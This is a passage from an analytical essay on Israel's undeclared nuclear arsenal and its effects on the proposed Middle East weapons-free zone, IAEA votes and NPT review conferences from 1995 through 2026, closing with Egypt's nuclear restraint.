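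Acknowledgement would make that debate more honest, but it would not make the policy consistent. Unless Washington also changed its treatment of the arsenal, it would still be demanding from Iran what it does not demand from Israel. Another of Cirincione's readers argued that American negotiators would gain credibility if Israel accepted the same constraints as Iran, but getting Israel to accept them would require the pressure Washington gave up in 1969.

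The argument about escalation is more urgent because the two countries are fighting a war together. Castro suggested to CNN that it was risky for the United States not to know Israel's red line, and he called the policy of ambiguity "reckless and dangerous". Cirincione worries that Israel might use a nuclear weapon on an Iranian nuclear site that conventional bombs had failed to destroy.

Officials can plan in private while staying silent in public, and there are signs that they have. Husseini quotes a *Washington Post* report in which an administration official described "a low boil of unease" about what could lead Israel to use nuclear weapons. Officials had "frequently" discussed whether it might do so if missiles overwhelmed its air defences and killed very large numbers of civilians. They can also ask Israel about its red lines in confidence. Castro may therefore be wrong that nobody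 is planning, but the executive branch has not given Congress enough information for him to check.

A classified briefing would address much of that complaint. Washington could tell the relevant committees about its own contingency plans and what it knows of Israeli doctrine without making a public statement, so the 1969 understanding would survive. Members could then consider Israel's red lines when voting on the war, but they would have to keep what they learned secret, even from their voters.

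## The proposed weapons-free zone and the dispute over what comes first

Unlike Washington, Israel's neighbours speak openly about the arsenal. For half a century they have raised it mostly by proposing a Middle East zone whose members would all give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Israel says it shares the goal but disagrees with Egypt and the other Arab states about the order of the steps, and that disagreement has blocked every attempt to negotiate the zone.

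### What the zone would be

The zone would cover 24 states, the 22 members of the Arab League plus Iran and Israel. *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) defines the region this way. Pakistan lies outside it, as does Turkey, which analysts believe hosts American nuclear bombs.

Treaties already ban nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia. None required a member to dismantle an existing arsenal. The closest case is South Africa, which had destroyed its bombs before African states signed their treaty in 1996.

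Governments have not agreed a text for the Middle East zone, but the second session of a UN conference on it, held in 2021, produced a fairly clear outline, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Members would promise not to research, make, test, stockpile or possess nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to keep other countries' weapons off their territory. Some delegates wanted to include territorial waters. In a separate protocol, the five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members, a pledge known as a negative security assurance.

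Existing agencies would do most of the inspecting. The IAEA would apply safeguards to every nuclear facility, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons would cover chemical weapons. Biological weapons have no inspectorate, so the zone's members would have to create one or go without inspections. Some delegates have suggested a regional body to supplement the existing agencies.

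Ordinary safeguards are best at checking what a state has declared. An extra agreement, the additional protocol, gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activity. The Central Asian treaty makes the protocol compulsory. Many delegations at the UN conference insist that it stay voluntary, and Egypt wants every state under ordinary safeguards before anyone discusses making the protocol universal. This weakens the proposal on the point Israel doubts most, whether inspectors would find a secret reactor.

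### From Iran's proposal to Egypt's

Iran, then ruled by the Shah, proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone to the UN General Assembly in 1974, with Egypt as co-sponsor. No country voted against the resolution, but Israel abstained, arguing that the states of the region should negotiate a zone directly with one another. From 1980 until 2018, Israel joined the consensus each year when the Assembly repeated the call, and joining required little of it as long as no negotiations followed.

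Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but delayed ratifying it because Israel would not join. It ratified anyway in 1981, and Egyptian diplomats have complained ever since that Israel did not reciprocate.

President Hosni Mubarak widened the proposal in April 1990 to cover all weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and earlier that month Saddam Hussein had threatened to burn half of Israel with chemical weapons if it attacked Iraq. Mubarak's version covered both Arab chemical weapons and Israel's nuclear ones, so each side would have something to give up. A year later the Security Council mentioned the wider zone as a goal in Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War.

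The wider list also gave Egypt something to withhold. It has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and says it will not do so until Israel joins the NPT. Israel signed the convention but has not ratified it.

### Peace first or safeguards first

The IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2024) summarises the arguments both sides made at the agency's General Conference in September 2024. Israel's ambassador, Ronen Shaul, said the "prerequisites" for a zone were a comprehensive and durable peace and full compliance by every state in the region with its non-proliferation obligations. He named four NPT members that had broken the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. He added that several Arab states did not recognise Israel and that Iran called for its destruction.

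Uganda's delegate, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, replied that there was "no automatic sequence" that put peace before safeguards, and that safeguards would help bring peace. Iraq's delegate argued that joining the NPT would be the first step in building the confidence Israel demanded, and called Iraq's own past a flimsy pretext.

Israel has strong examples of secret nuclear programmes that a government relying on the NPT alone would have missed. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's programme only after the 1991 war, Libya gave up its own in 2003, and Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007 before inspectors knew of it. But these examples are reasons to inspect every country more intrusively, and Israel has kept inspectors out of Dimona.

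Israel's condition is also hard to meet, since any one state could delay the zone indefinitely by cheating or by refusing to recognise Israel. Peace with Egypt in 1979 and with Jordan in 1994 brought no visible change in Israel's nuclear policy.

The Arab sequence, with disarmament before peace, would put the greater risk on Israel. A government can withdraw recognition in a day, but Israel would need much longer to rebuild its arsenal after dismantling its warheads and opening its plants to inspectors. Arab governments can answer that they took their own risk when they gave up the option of building nuclear weapons while Israel had an undeclared arsenal.

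The two orders are more compatible than they look, because states can negotiate a treaty before it binds them. Brazil ratified the Latin American treaty in 1968 but left its obligations suspended until 1994, when it was satisfied with its neighbours' positions. Israel could in principle help write a Middle East treaty that took effect only once Israel's conditions were met. Shaul worded his prerequisites as conditions for establishing the zone, not for discussing it.

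### The talks of 1992 to 1995

Israel and its neighbours have discussed arms control together in only one official forum, the working group on arms control and regional security. The United States and Russia sponsored the group after the Madrid peace conference of 1991, and it met from 1992. Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and several other Arab states took part alongside Israel.

Israel wanted to begin with measures that would lower the risk of accidental war, such as advance notice of military exercises, a shared communications network and joint procedures for rescues at sea. It wanted to leave nuclear weapons until the end, after peace. Egypt accepted such measures but wanted the nuclear question on the agenda from the start, with Israel's signature of the NPT as the first step. Its diplomats feared that the group would normalize relations with Israel while leaving the arsenal untouched.

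Officials made progress on the smaller measures, and the IAEA joined the group's work in 1994. But the delegates could not agree on what a joint declaration should say about nuclear weapons. Shimon Peres, then Israel's foreign minister, reportedly offered to discuss a zone two years after a comprehensive peace, but Egypt found that too distant. The group held its last full meeting in Tunis in December 1994. Its work stopped during 1995, and even the measures both sides had been willing to accept lapsed.

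Egypt was only one reason for the failure. The sponsors had not invited Iran, Iraq or Libya, and Syria refused to come. Shaul listed the same four states as violators thirty years later. Even if Israel had agreed to discuss its weapons, the governments it feared most were absent and could not have offered anything in return.

### A conference with two empty places

In December 2018, over Israeli and American objections, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to hold a one-week conference in New York every year until the states of the region concluded a treaty. It based the conference on a resolution that NPT members had adopted in 1995, and invited every state in the region and the five recognised nuclear powers. The region's states must take all decisions by consensus.

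This rule gives Israel a veto, but Israel has never attended the UN conference. It says it favours a direct regional dialogue "emanating from within the region", as its ambassador put it in a letter to the IAEA. The conference came instead from a majority vote in New York, and its mandate rests on a treaty Israel never joined. The United States has also stayed away, though Britain, China, France and Russia attend as observers. Egypt's delegate said in 2024 that the organisers left the two absentees' places empty to show that the invitation still stood.

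Twenty-two of the 24 members attended the sixth session in November 2025, under Morocco's presidency. Israel was absent, as probably was the Comoros, which sent no credentials and gave no speech. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025), members agreed that security assurances from the nuclear powers should be unconditional and legally binding, and that the treaty should have a procedure for raising doubts about compliance. They differed over whether to include fact-finding missions, which some thought needed more study. They asked each president of the conference to meet the UN Secretary-General about bringing in the absent states, and chose Oman to preside next.

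Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed "tangible and steady progress". The progress is modest, since the session produced no draft treaty. With Israel absent, the delegates are also refining rules for states that have already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The session's report makes it no easier for Israel to attend. It condemns Israel's attacks on Gaza, Lebanon, Iran and others, and demands that Israel join the NPT "without delay" as a state without nuclear weapons. Israel could have blocked those sentences by attending, but it evidently thinks recognising the forum would harm it more than the criticism does.

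Muscat Daily's *Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a working committee met in September 2026 to discuss how members could structure and enforce a treaty. The seventh session followed from 16 to 20 November. Al-Manar, the television channel of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, reported that Oman's ambassador, Omar Al Kathiri, urged the absent states to join and promised attention to everyone's legitimate concerns. News accounts of the week describe speeches and appeals but no agreed text.

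Iran's envoy, Gholamhossein Darzi, demanded in his speech that the conference condemn the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025 and February 2026. He also condemned neighbouring countries that had provided bases for the attacks, according to ABNA24's *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation* (2026). Those neighbours were presumably also members of the conference, and their quarrel with Iran suggests that a treaty would not be easy to reach even if Israel attended.

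The Iranian daily Javan reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian envoy, called Israel's absence the main obstacle and said the American absence was regrettable but made no practical difference. The talks can continue without Washington, but a finished zone would need an American signature on the protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against states in the zone. Israel also has less reason to attend while its patron stays away.

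### Votes at the IAEA

Arab governments also pursue the dispute at the IAEA, under two agenda items. Under the older one, Egypt proposes a resolution every year asking for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East. Members adopted it by consensus until 2006. American officials say the sponsors then abandoned an agreed approach. In 2024 it passed by 112 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Israel and the United States. Israel cast the only vote against one paragraph, which in its view implied that joining the NPT was a means to peace. Ahram Online's *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt’s resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025) reports 120 votes in favour the next year. In September 2026 the resolution passed by 112 votes to none, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

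These majorities have produced very little. In 1991 the conference asked the agency's director general to prepare a model safeguards agreement for the region, and in 2025 a successor was still looking for the common ground needed to write it. In 2000 members asked for a forum on the experience of other weapons-free zones. Disagreement within the region about the agenda delayed it until November 2011, when it met for two days.

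The other item is titled "Israeli nuclear capabilities". A resolution under it passed once, in 2009, and every later attempt failed. The 2009 resolution expressed concern about those capabilities and called on Israel to join the NPT and accept safeguards on all its facilities.

| Year | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | Rejected |
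| 2014 | 45 | 58 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | Rejected |

Support fell by only six votes over these years, while opposition grew by sixteen. Common Dreams' *UN Stamps Out Measure to Reign In Nuclear Israel* (2013) reports that Arab states brought the 2013 draft out of frustration that a conference on the zone planned for 2012 had not met, and that the United States vigorously opposed the draft. In a July 2025 letter, published by the IAEA as *Communication received from the Resident Representative of Israel* (2025), Shaul noted that the Arab states had tabled no draft in the previous nine years and asked them to drop the item from the agenda. They have kept it, and delegates give speeches on it each year.

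Egypt's resolution and the failed drafts call for much the same action from Israel, but Egypt's text applies to the whole region, while the drafts single out Israel. Britain, France and Germany voted for Egypt's version in 2024, and Western governments generally opposed the drafts. Some opponents reasonably argued that singling out one country would spoil the chances of regional talks. As a result, governments endorsed the rule by large majorities but declined to name the state that breaks with it. Many countries besides the United States therefore tacitly tolerate Israel's arsenal.

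### Bargaining over weapons nobody admits

Opacity makes the dispute over sequence harder to settle because it rules out partial concessions. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to destroy their medium-range missiles because each admitted having them and told the other how many it had. Israel cannot offer to cap its warheads, reduce them in stages or trade some of them for Arab concessions, since any such offer would confirm that they exist. It can only stay outside the NPT or join with nothing to declare.

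Careful wording can get around part of the problem. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush proposed that every state in the region stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Israel could have accepted this without admitting anything, because the ban was general. But inspectors would have had to enter Dimona to verify it, and they would have found the separation plant. Enforcing such an agreement would therefore probably end Israel's policy of opacity.

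South Africa showed that a state can disarm without first admitting that it has a bomb. It dismantled its weapons in secret, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed them only in 1993. But South Africa gave up its arsenal for its own reasons and needed no concession from its neighbours. Israel, by its own account, would disarm only in return for changes in the region, so it would need to bargain.

Israel rejects the idea that its silence is the obstacle. In his letter, Shaul describes "a responsible policy of self-restraint in the nuclear realm" and blames Middle Eastern states that violate their commitments and pursue banned weapons. Supporters of this view can add that hotlines and notice of exercises require no admission from anyone, and delegates to the talks of the 1990s did agree on much of that agenda. But Egypt gave up on the talks because it had no assurance that they would ever reach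 the nuclear question. Peres's reported offer went about as far as opacity allowed. He could suggest how soon talks about a zone might begin after peace was reached, which has still not happened, but he could not tell Egypt what Israel would bring to them.

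## How the demand has been used at the treaty's review conferences

Egypt had more leverage in the NPT than it ever had in the regional arms control talks. In 1995, the year those talks stopped, the treaty's members had to decide how long the treaty would last, and the United States badly wanted them to agree. Egypt and the other Arab states could not make Israel sign, but they could make the decision awkward for the United States, Israel's patron. They have made agreement harder to reach in much the same way at most review conferences since.

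### The price of a permanent treaty

The NPT was not permanent at first because several governments in the 1960s, including those of West Germany and Italy, were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons for ever under an untried treaty. Article X therefore required members to meet 25 years after the treaty came into force and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They met in New York in April and May 1995.

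The United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension of the treaty. Many developing countries preferred fixed periods, because each renewal would let them ask what the five nuclear powers had done about disarmament. Egypt withheld its support for a permanent treaty, saying that it could not renounce the bomb for good while Israel stayed outside, and other Arab governments took the same position.

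Egypt could not stop the extension, because more than 100 of the roughly 178 members, already a majority, had signed a Canadian proposal to make the treaty permanent. But Egypt and its allies could insist on a vote. The result would have bound the losing side, but it would have weakened members' belief that the treaty's rules were fair enough to follow without being forced. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, looked for a package that would make a vote unnecessary.

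Members adopted a package of three decisions and a resolution on the Middle East. The decisions were to strengthen the review process, set principles for disarmament and non-proliferation, and extend the treaty indefinitely. Arab delegations had drafted a version of the resolution that named Israel. The United States would not accept the name, and the Arab delegations would not sponsor a text without it. So the United States, Britain and Russia, the three governments that hold the treaty's official documents, sponsored the resolution.

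The resolution called on every state in the region that had not joined the treaty to do so and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. It also called for practical steps towards a Middle East zone and asked all NPT members, particularly the five nuclear powers, to do their utmost to help establish one. In 1995 the call to join applied to Oman, Djibouti and the United Arab Emirates as well as Israel. By 1997 all but Israel had joined.

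Dhanapala then declared the extension adopted without a vote. Several delegations recorded objections immediately afterwards, so the Arab Group's later claim that members extended the treaty "by consensus" overstates the agreement. The claim appears in a 2019 working paper that the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints.

The Arab states made a poor bargain. The United States immediately got a permanent treaty, in return for a request that had no deadline and was addressed to a state that was not a member. The extension decision had no clause to reopen the question if nothing happened. Extending the treaty for a fixed period would have let the Arab states withhold their support again, but they did not have the votes for that, so they could offer only their acquiescence to a permanent extension.

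In 2000 the members agreed in writing that the resolution was an essential part of the basis on which they had extended the treaty without a vote. The United States joined that consensus, which makes it hard for American officials to treat the resolution as a side issue. In 2025, 145 states voted for a UN resolution repeating the point, six voted against it, and 30 abstained.

### A name in 2000 and a date in 2010

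Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so a single member can block one by objecting. Egypt could no longer use the treaty's extension as leverage, but it could still block a final document that the nuclear powers wanted.

At the 2000 conference the Arab states succeeded in having Israel named, which they had failed to do in 1995. The members reaffirmed "the importance of Israel's accession" to the treaty and of safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. They also agreed that the 1995 resolution would remain valid until its aims were achieved. In the same document the five nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The conference nearly failed because American and Iraqi delegates argued into an extra day over how to describe Iraq's compliance.

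The United States gave up little by naming Israel, since the sentence set no date and arranged no meeting. Naming Israel also did not break the 1969 understanding, because calling on Israel to join the treaty and open its facilities does not amount to saying that it has nuclear weapons.

The 2005 conference produced no substantive document. Delegates spent more than half of the four weeks arguing over the agenda and the programme of work. President George W. Bush's administration did not want to be held to the disarmament promises of 2000. Egypt insisted that the earlier commitments still stood, including those on the Middle East, and Iran resisted criticism of its enrichment programme. Egypt's demand contributed to the failure, but the American refusal to build on the 2000 document would probably have caused it on its own.

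By 2010 President Barack Obama had made nuclear disarmament one of his main foreign policy themes and needed a success. Egypt, as chair of the Non-Aligned Movement, had influence over many votes besides its own. It got the most concrete promise so far, that the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution would convene a conference of all the states of the region in 2012 on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The final document named Israel again but did not name Iran, although the IAEA had been reporting on Iran's unresolved safeguards problems for years.

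Delegates applauded when the members adopted the document. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) recalls this as the last time a review conference agreed on a substantive document. Obama welcomed the agreement but objected to singling out Israel. Within a day, Israel called the document "deeply flawed" and announced that it would not take part in carrying it out. The three sponsors had promised a conference that "all" the states of the region would attend without getting the agreement of Israel, whose attendance mattered most.

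### The Helsinki conference that never met

The organisers chose Finland as host and a Finnish diplomat, Jaakko Laajava, as facilitator. He started work in October 2011 and consulted governments across the region. Iran announced on 6 November 2012 that it would attend. The promise carried little risk if, as seems likely, Iran expected Israel to stay away.

On 23 November the United States announced that the conference could not take place that year. The other organisers issued separate statements that differed on what should happen next. The Russian foreign ministry accepted a postponement only if the states of the region consented, and wanted a new date no later than April 2013. Britain hoped for a conference in 2013 but set no date. The United States mentioned no date, blamed conditions in the region and the lack of agreement on terms, and said it would not back a meeting that exposed any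 state there to "pressure or isolation".

That condition removed most of what Egypt had bargained for, since the Arab states wanted the conference in order to put pressure on Israel. The American statement also called peace and full compliance "essential precursors" to a zone, which is Israel's position in the dispute over which should come first. The United States was both an organiser of the conference and the patron of Israel, which did not want to attend, and it put Israel's interests first when the two roles conflicted.

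In April 2013, Egypt's delegation walked out of a meeting in Geneva to prepare for the next review conference, and stayed away for the rest of the session. It complained that others expected Egypt to honour its concessions while they ignored what it had received in return. Egypt did not leave the treaty, and it attended later meetings.

Between October 2013 and June 2014, Israeli officials met those of several Arab states in Switzerland for five rounds of consultations about a Helsinki conference. In a paper for the 2015 review conference, Israel described these as the first direct talks on the subject in more than twenty years. It said that it had been the first state in the region to accept Laajava's invitation, that the Arab Group accepted eight months later, and that the Arab delegates broke off after the fifth round to seek new instructions. It also said it had accepted two invitations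 to a sixth round that never took place.

The specific dates in this account support the conclusion that Israel was not simply boycotting, but its conditions explain some of the Arab impatience. Israel would set a date only after the parties had agreed on the agenda, the terms of reference and the concluding document, so it could have kept the conference from opening by withholding agreement on the concluding document. It also wanted the agenda to cover regional security broadly, while the Arab states wanted to discuss the weapons ban they had been promised. The same disagreement had ended the talks of the 1990s, and Laajava had no new way to resolve it.

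### Consensus lost over the zone in 2015

In May 2015 the Arab Group asked the review conference to take the matter away from the facilitator and the three sponsors. Under the final draft, which reflected much of the group's plan, the UN Secretary-General would have convened the zone conference by 1 March 2016, whether or not the region had agreed on an agenda. Decisions there would have required consensus, so nobody could have outvoted Israel, but Israel could no longer have delayed the opening.

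The United States, Britain and Canada refused to accept the draft, and the review conference ended without a document. The American delegation called the deadline arbitrary and accused Egypt and other Arab states of insisting on unworkable conditions. Israel had sent an observer for the first time in twenty years. As a non-member it had no vote, but the three members objected to the part of the draft it disliked. According to an Iranian working paper, Israel's prime minister thanked Obama afterwards.

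The Arab Group says the three governments acted "to serve the interests of Israel", and Iran's paper accuses Washington of giving in to Israeli pressure. There was probably some pressure, but it is not needed to explain the result. The Obama administration had already said in 2012 that it would not support a conference that left a state in the region under pressure, and the draft required such a conference. Egypt must have known this, and may have judged that making the Americans refuse openly was worth more than another vague promise.

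Elbahtimy writes that the 2015 clash over the Middle East hid wide disappointment with a draft that many members found weak on disarmament. But those members had not been prepared to block it, and the conference failed to reach agreement because of the dispute over the zone.

After 2015 the Arab states took their demand to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough and the United States has no veto. In 2018 the Assembly created an annual conference that closely resembles the one the United States had refused. In 2022 the conference's members insisted that it did not replace the 1995 resolution, so the Arab states could still press their demand at the review conferences.

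### Ukraine in 2022

The pandemic delayed the next review conference until August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia alone rejected the final draft, because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had seized. The zone played no part in the failure. The UN conference on the zone probably helped prevent a dispute, because the Arab states no longer needed a review conference to order a meeting and could settle for a text that noted the existing one.

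Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts this with 1985, when members reached consensus even though Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union had set aside their disputes to protect the treaty, but in 2022 Russia blocked consensus.

### Four weeks and five drafts in 2026

The eleventh review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, two months after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran for the second time in a year. On the first day, American delegates objected to Iran becoming one of the conference's many vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial role.

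The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid the usual last-minute rush. In 2022 delegates had first seen a full draft in the final week. Viet circulated his in the second week, which left time for four revisions. The first revisions barely changed its length. Delegates began going through the second revision on the Monday of the last week, but after two full sessions they had not finished commenting on the preamble. Viet moved the negotiations behind closed doors and cut the operative part of the text, which sets out what members undertake to do, from 93 paragraphs to 45, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026).

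The language on Iran changed more than the length.

| Draft | Date | Main language on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Concern about its safeguards record, and "grave concerns" about the attacks on its nuclear sites |
| First revision | 13 May | Support for a diplomatic solution and a call for cooperation over undeclared material; no mention of the attacks on Iran |
| Second revision | 17 May | Still in favour of a diplomatic solution and cooperation |
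| Third revision | 21 May | Diplomatic solution removed; "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" added |
| Final draft | 22 May | The same sentence, inside a bracketed paragraph |

On the last day, the paragraph on Iran was the only one in the draft that still had brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), citing anonymous diplomats, reports that the American delegation insisted on keeping a sentence about Iran's breaches of its safeguards obligations. Iran rejected the sentence. It also objected that the drafters had removed the zero draft's reference to the attacks on its safeguarded facilities, a reference the Americans had opposed. The text would have criticised Iran, a treaty member without nuclear weapons, but not the two nuclear-armed states that bombed its facilities,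 the United States and Israel, the latter of which is outside the treaty.

The first revision had tried to avoid both disputes by having members express grave concern about attacks on any peaceful nuclear facility, without naming a country. Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* called this approach perhaps the only way forward. Iran's delegates did not want the general wording to replace the specific one, and they also rejected even a mild mention of "concerns regarding Iran's nuclear programme". The Americans wanted the text to mention those concerns without naming Iran as a victim of attacks.

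Read literally, the disputed sentence asked for nothing new, since Iran had already promised in the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. But no other member had to accept a sentence about itself, and the words "can never" could also be read as denying Iran every member's right to withdraw under Article X. Iran's objection to being singled out was much like Israel's in 2010, but Iran, as a member, could veto criticism of itself, while Israel had to rely on friendly states.

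Viet circulated the final draft around midnight on 22 May. He had dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons, on the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries, and on the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. Early that evening he announced that he would not put the draft forward for adoption. A formal decision on the text would have forced either Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, to object in public. Viet told reporters that nobody had blocked consensus, because he had seen there was none.

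The United States and Iran still blamed each other in the closing session, which United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the other members hostage. Iran's delegate described the war and accused the Americans, the British and the French of breaking their own promise to disarm. The Americans then proposed adopting the section on improving future reviews separately, but this also failed because China and Russia refused to split the package.

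### The zone in the last draft, and Egypt's response

The final draft still had a section on the Middle East, but it offered the Arab states very little. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who had attended these conferences since the 1980s, compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) writes that an earlier draft would have had members reaffirm the 1995 resolution, call on states in the region outside the treaty to join without further delay, and endorse the UN conference on the zone. In the last draft, he writes, the reference to Israel joining the treaty had almost vanished, and the special responsibility of the three sponsors had become a vague hope.

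Rauf also reports that members would only have "recalled" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. In diplomatic language, recalling a commitment means noting that it exists, while reaffirming it means renewing it. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, reads the draft more generously, as reaffirming those decisions. On either reading, the 1995 resolution would have stayed on the record, and nobody would have had to do anything new about Israel.

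The Arab Group complained in its closing statement that the draft met none of its main demands. But published accounts of the last day do not list the zone among the disputes that stopped agreement, so Arab governments may have been ready to accept a much weaker text than the one they had fought for in 2015. One reason was Iran, which some Gulf delegations wanted the conference to condemn more harshly, according to Elbahtimy. Iran and the Gulf states also exchanged sharp replies on the floor. Before 2026, Iran and the Arab states had usually joined in opposing Israel's exemption.

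Egypt's foreign ministry responded on 26 May in a statement that El Balad published. The ministry regretted a missed opportunity but blamed no country. It insisted that the results of earlier conferences remained in force, above all the 1995 resolution, which it called a central part of the deal that had allowed the treaty's extension. It also asked states outside the treaty, particularly in the Middle East, to join without nuclear weapons. The statement contained no threat to leave the treaty. Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reports that in September the ministry was still stressing the NPT's central role in international peace.

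### Which failures the exception caused

Four of the six review conferences since 1995 have ended without a substantive final document, but only one of them failed mainly because of Israel.

| Year | Final document | Part played by Israel's exception |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Adopted | Members named Israel and renewed the 1995 resolution |
| 2005 | None | One of several disputes |
| 2010 | Adopted | Members promised a zone conference for 2012 |
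| 2015 | None | Main cause |
| 2022 | None | None; Russia objected to language on Ukraine |
| 2026 | None | Indirect, through the Israeli and American strikes on Iran |

The 2026 failure is the hardest to classify. The delegates were not arguing about Israel's arsenal or the zone. Israel's part in the strikes gave Iran a grievance, but the United States had also bombed Iran, which would have objected to an American attack alone. Israel's arsenal made the complaint more persuasive, because one of the attackers had never accepted the rules Iran was accused of breaking, but it would be a stretch to say the arsenal caused the deadlock.

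Disputes over disarmament are a more likely common cause of the failed conferences. The 1980 and 1990 conferences also ended without a final document, largely because of disagreements over disarmament and nuclear testing. Flatoff and Kimball report that in 2026 the five nuclear powers cooperated only in removing specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. In its closing statement, the American delegation reminded members that "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Sethi and Samudra (2026) blame the failure on long-standing rifts among the members, not on any single state. They argue that these rifts could stay hidden at earlier conferences because the five nuclear powers were united and brought their allies along.

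Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over one regional issue. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even though they cannot ignore them. This is sensible advice about Ukraine and Iran, because a body that needs everyone's consent cannot judge a war between its members, but it fits the Middle East zone less well. The members themselves took up the zone in 1995 in exchange for making the treaty permanent, and Egypt could fairly object that the other side got its permanent treaty before proposing to drop the subject.

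Members reached agreement in 1995, 2000 and 2010 partly by promising something about Israel, and each promise was more specific than the last because the previous one had produced nothing. By 2015 the Arab states would accept only a fixed date, which the United States would not give. The 2010 agreement therefore helped cause the 2015 deadlock.

### What a failed conference changes

A failed review conference has almost no legal effect. The treaty has been permanent since 1995, and members remain bound by it whether or not they can agree on a review. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, made this point to reporters after the 2026 conference closed. Article VIII provides for the conferences but does not require them to produce a document, and a final document cannot amend the treaty, which has a separate amendment procedure.

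Earlier final documents do not lapse either, though governments disagree about their force. Rauf regards the 1995 resolution as incontestably valid in law until its goals are met. It is certainly still in effect as a commitment that the members made and renewed, but "incontestably" is too strong. Israel is not a party and owes nothing under it. The three sponsors promised only to try, so a breach would be hard to prove, and even a proven breach would not restore the treaty's expiry date.

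The practical effects are greater but easy to exaggerate. The IAEA keeps inspecting, because safeguards rest on its agreements with individual states. Members lose whatever the document would have started. In 2026 that was mainly a plan to question the five nuclear powers about their disarmament reports. Viet had already weakened the plan by moving the sessions from open meetings to private ones.

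Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Elbahtimy does not go that far, but he calls the view that the missing document hardly matters "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty gets its strength from its political authority and from members who keep investing in it, and that both decline when members cannot agree on the treaty's purpose. However, no member left after the failures of 2005, 2015 or 2022, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, less than three years after one of the most successful conferences. This record suggests that a conference's outcome is a poor guide to whether states will keep the treaty's main promise.

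When review conferences fail, dissatisfied members do take their work elsewhere. In 2017, two years after the 2015 conference collapsed over the zone, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in 2018 the Arab states took the zone to the General Assembly. The campaign for the ban treaty began before 2015, so the failed conference probably strengthened it without causing it. Neither move weakened anyone's NPT obligations, but both took effort away from the review process.

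The unkept promise of 1995 also gives governments a reason to refuse new obligations. Egypt has not accepted the additional protocol, which allows wider inspections, and it points to Israel's unsafeguarded facilities when asked to accept it. Other members cannot easily answer that argument, but it may not be Egypt's only reason. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some of its past nuclear experiments.

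## What the exception did to nuclear programmes in the region

Egypt's refusal of wider inspections does limited harm to the treaty. Israel's arsenal would have done much more if it had led other states in the region to build nuclear weapons. Defenders of opacity argue that Israel's silence let its neighbours accept its arsenal, while critics argue that the arsenal drove them to seek nuclear weapons of their own. Most of the evidence comes from six states. Egypt considered building a weapon but gave up the idea. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran pursued secret programmes, and Saudi Arabia has promised to match an Iranian bomb.

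### Egypt's restraint

When news of Dimona broke in December 1960, Nasser said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel made them. Egypt's only reactor, a 2-megawatt Soviet model at Inshas near Cairo, started up the next year. It could have made a few hundred grams of plutonium a year at most, far less than one bomb needs. During the 1960s Nasser's government tried to buy a larger reactor from Western companies and reportedly asked the Soviet Union for weapons, which Moscow refused. Historians disagree about how serious he was, but Egypt never built a plant to separate plutonium and spent far more on its army and rockets.

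The 1967 war left Egypt short of money and without the Sinai peninsula. Nasser signed the NPT the following year. His successor, Anwar Sadat, fought Israel with conventional forces in 1973, then turned to the United States and made peace in 1979 under a treaty that returned the Sinai. When Egypt ratified the NPT in February 1981, its officials wanted nuclear power stations, and Western suppliers would not sell them without safeguards on all Egyptian facilities. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Egypt within months.

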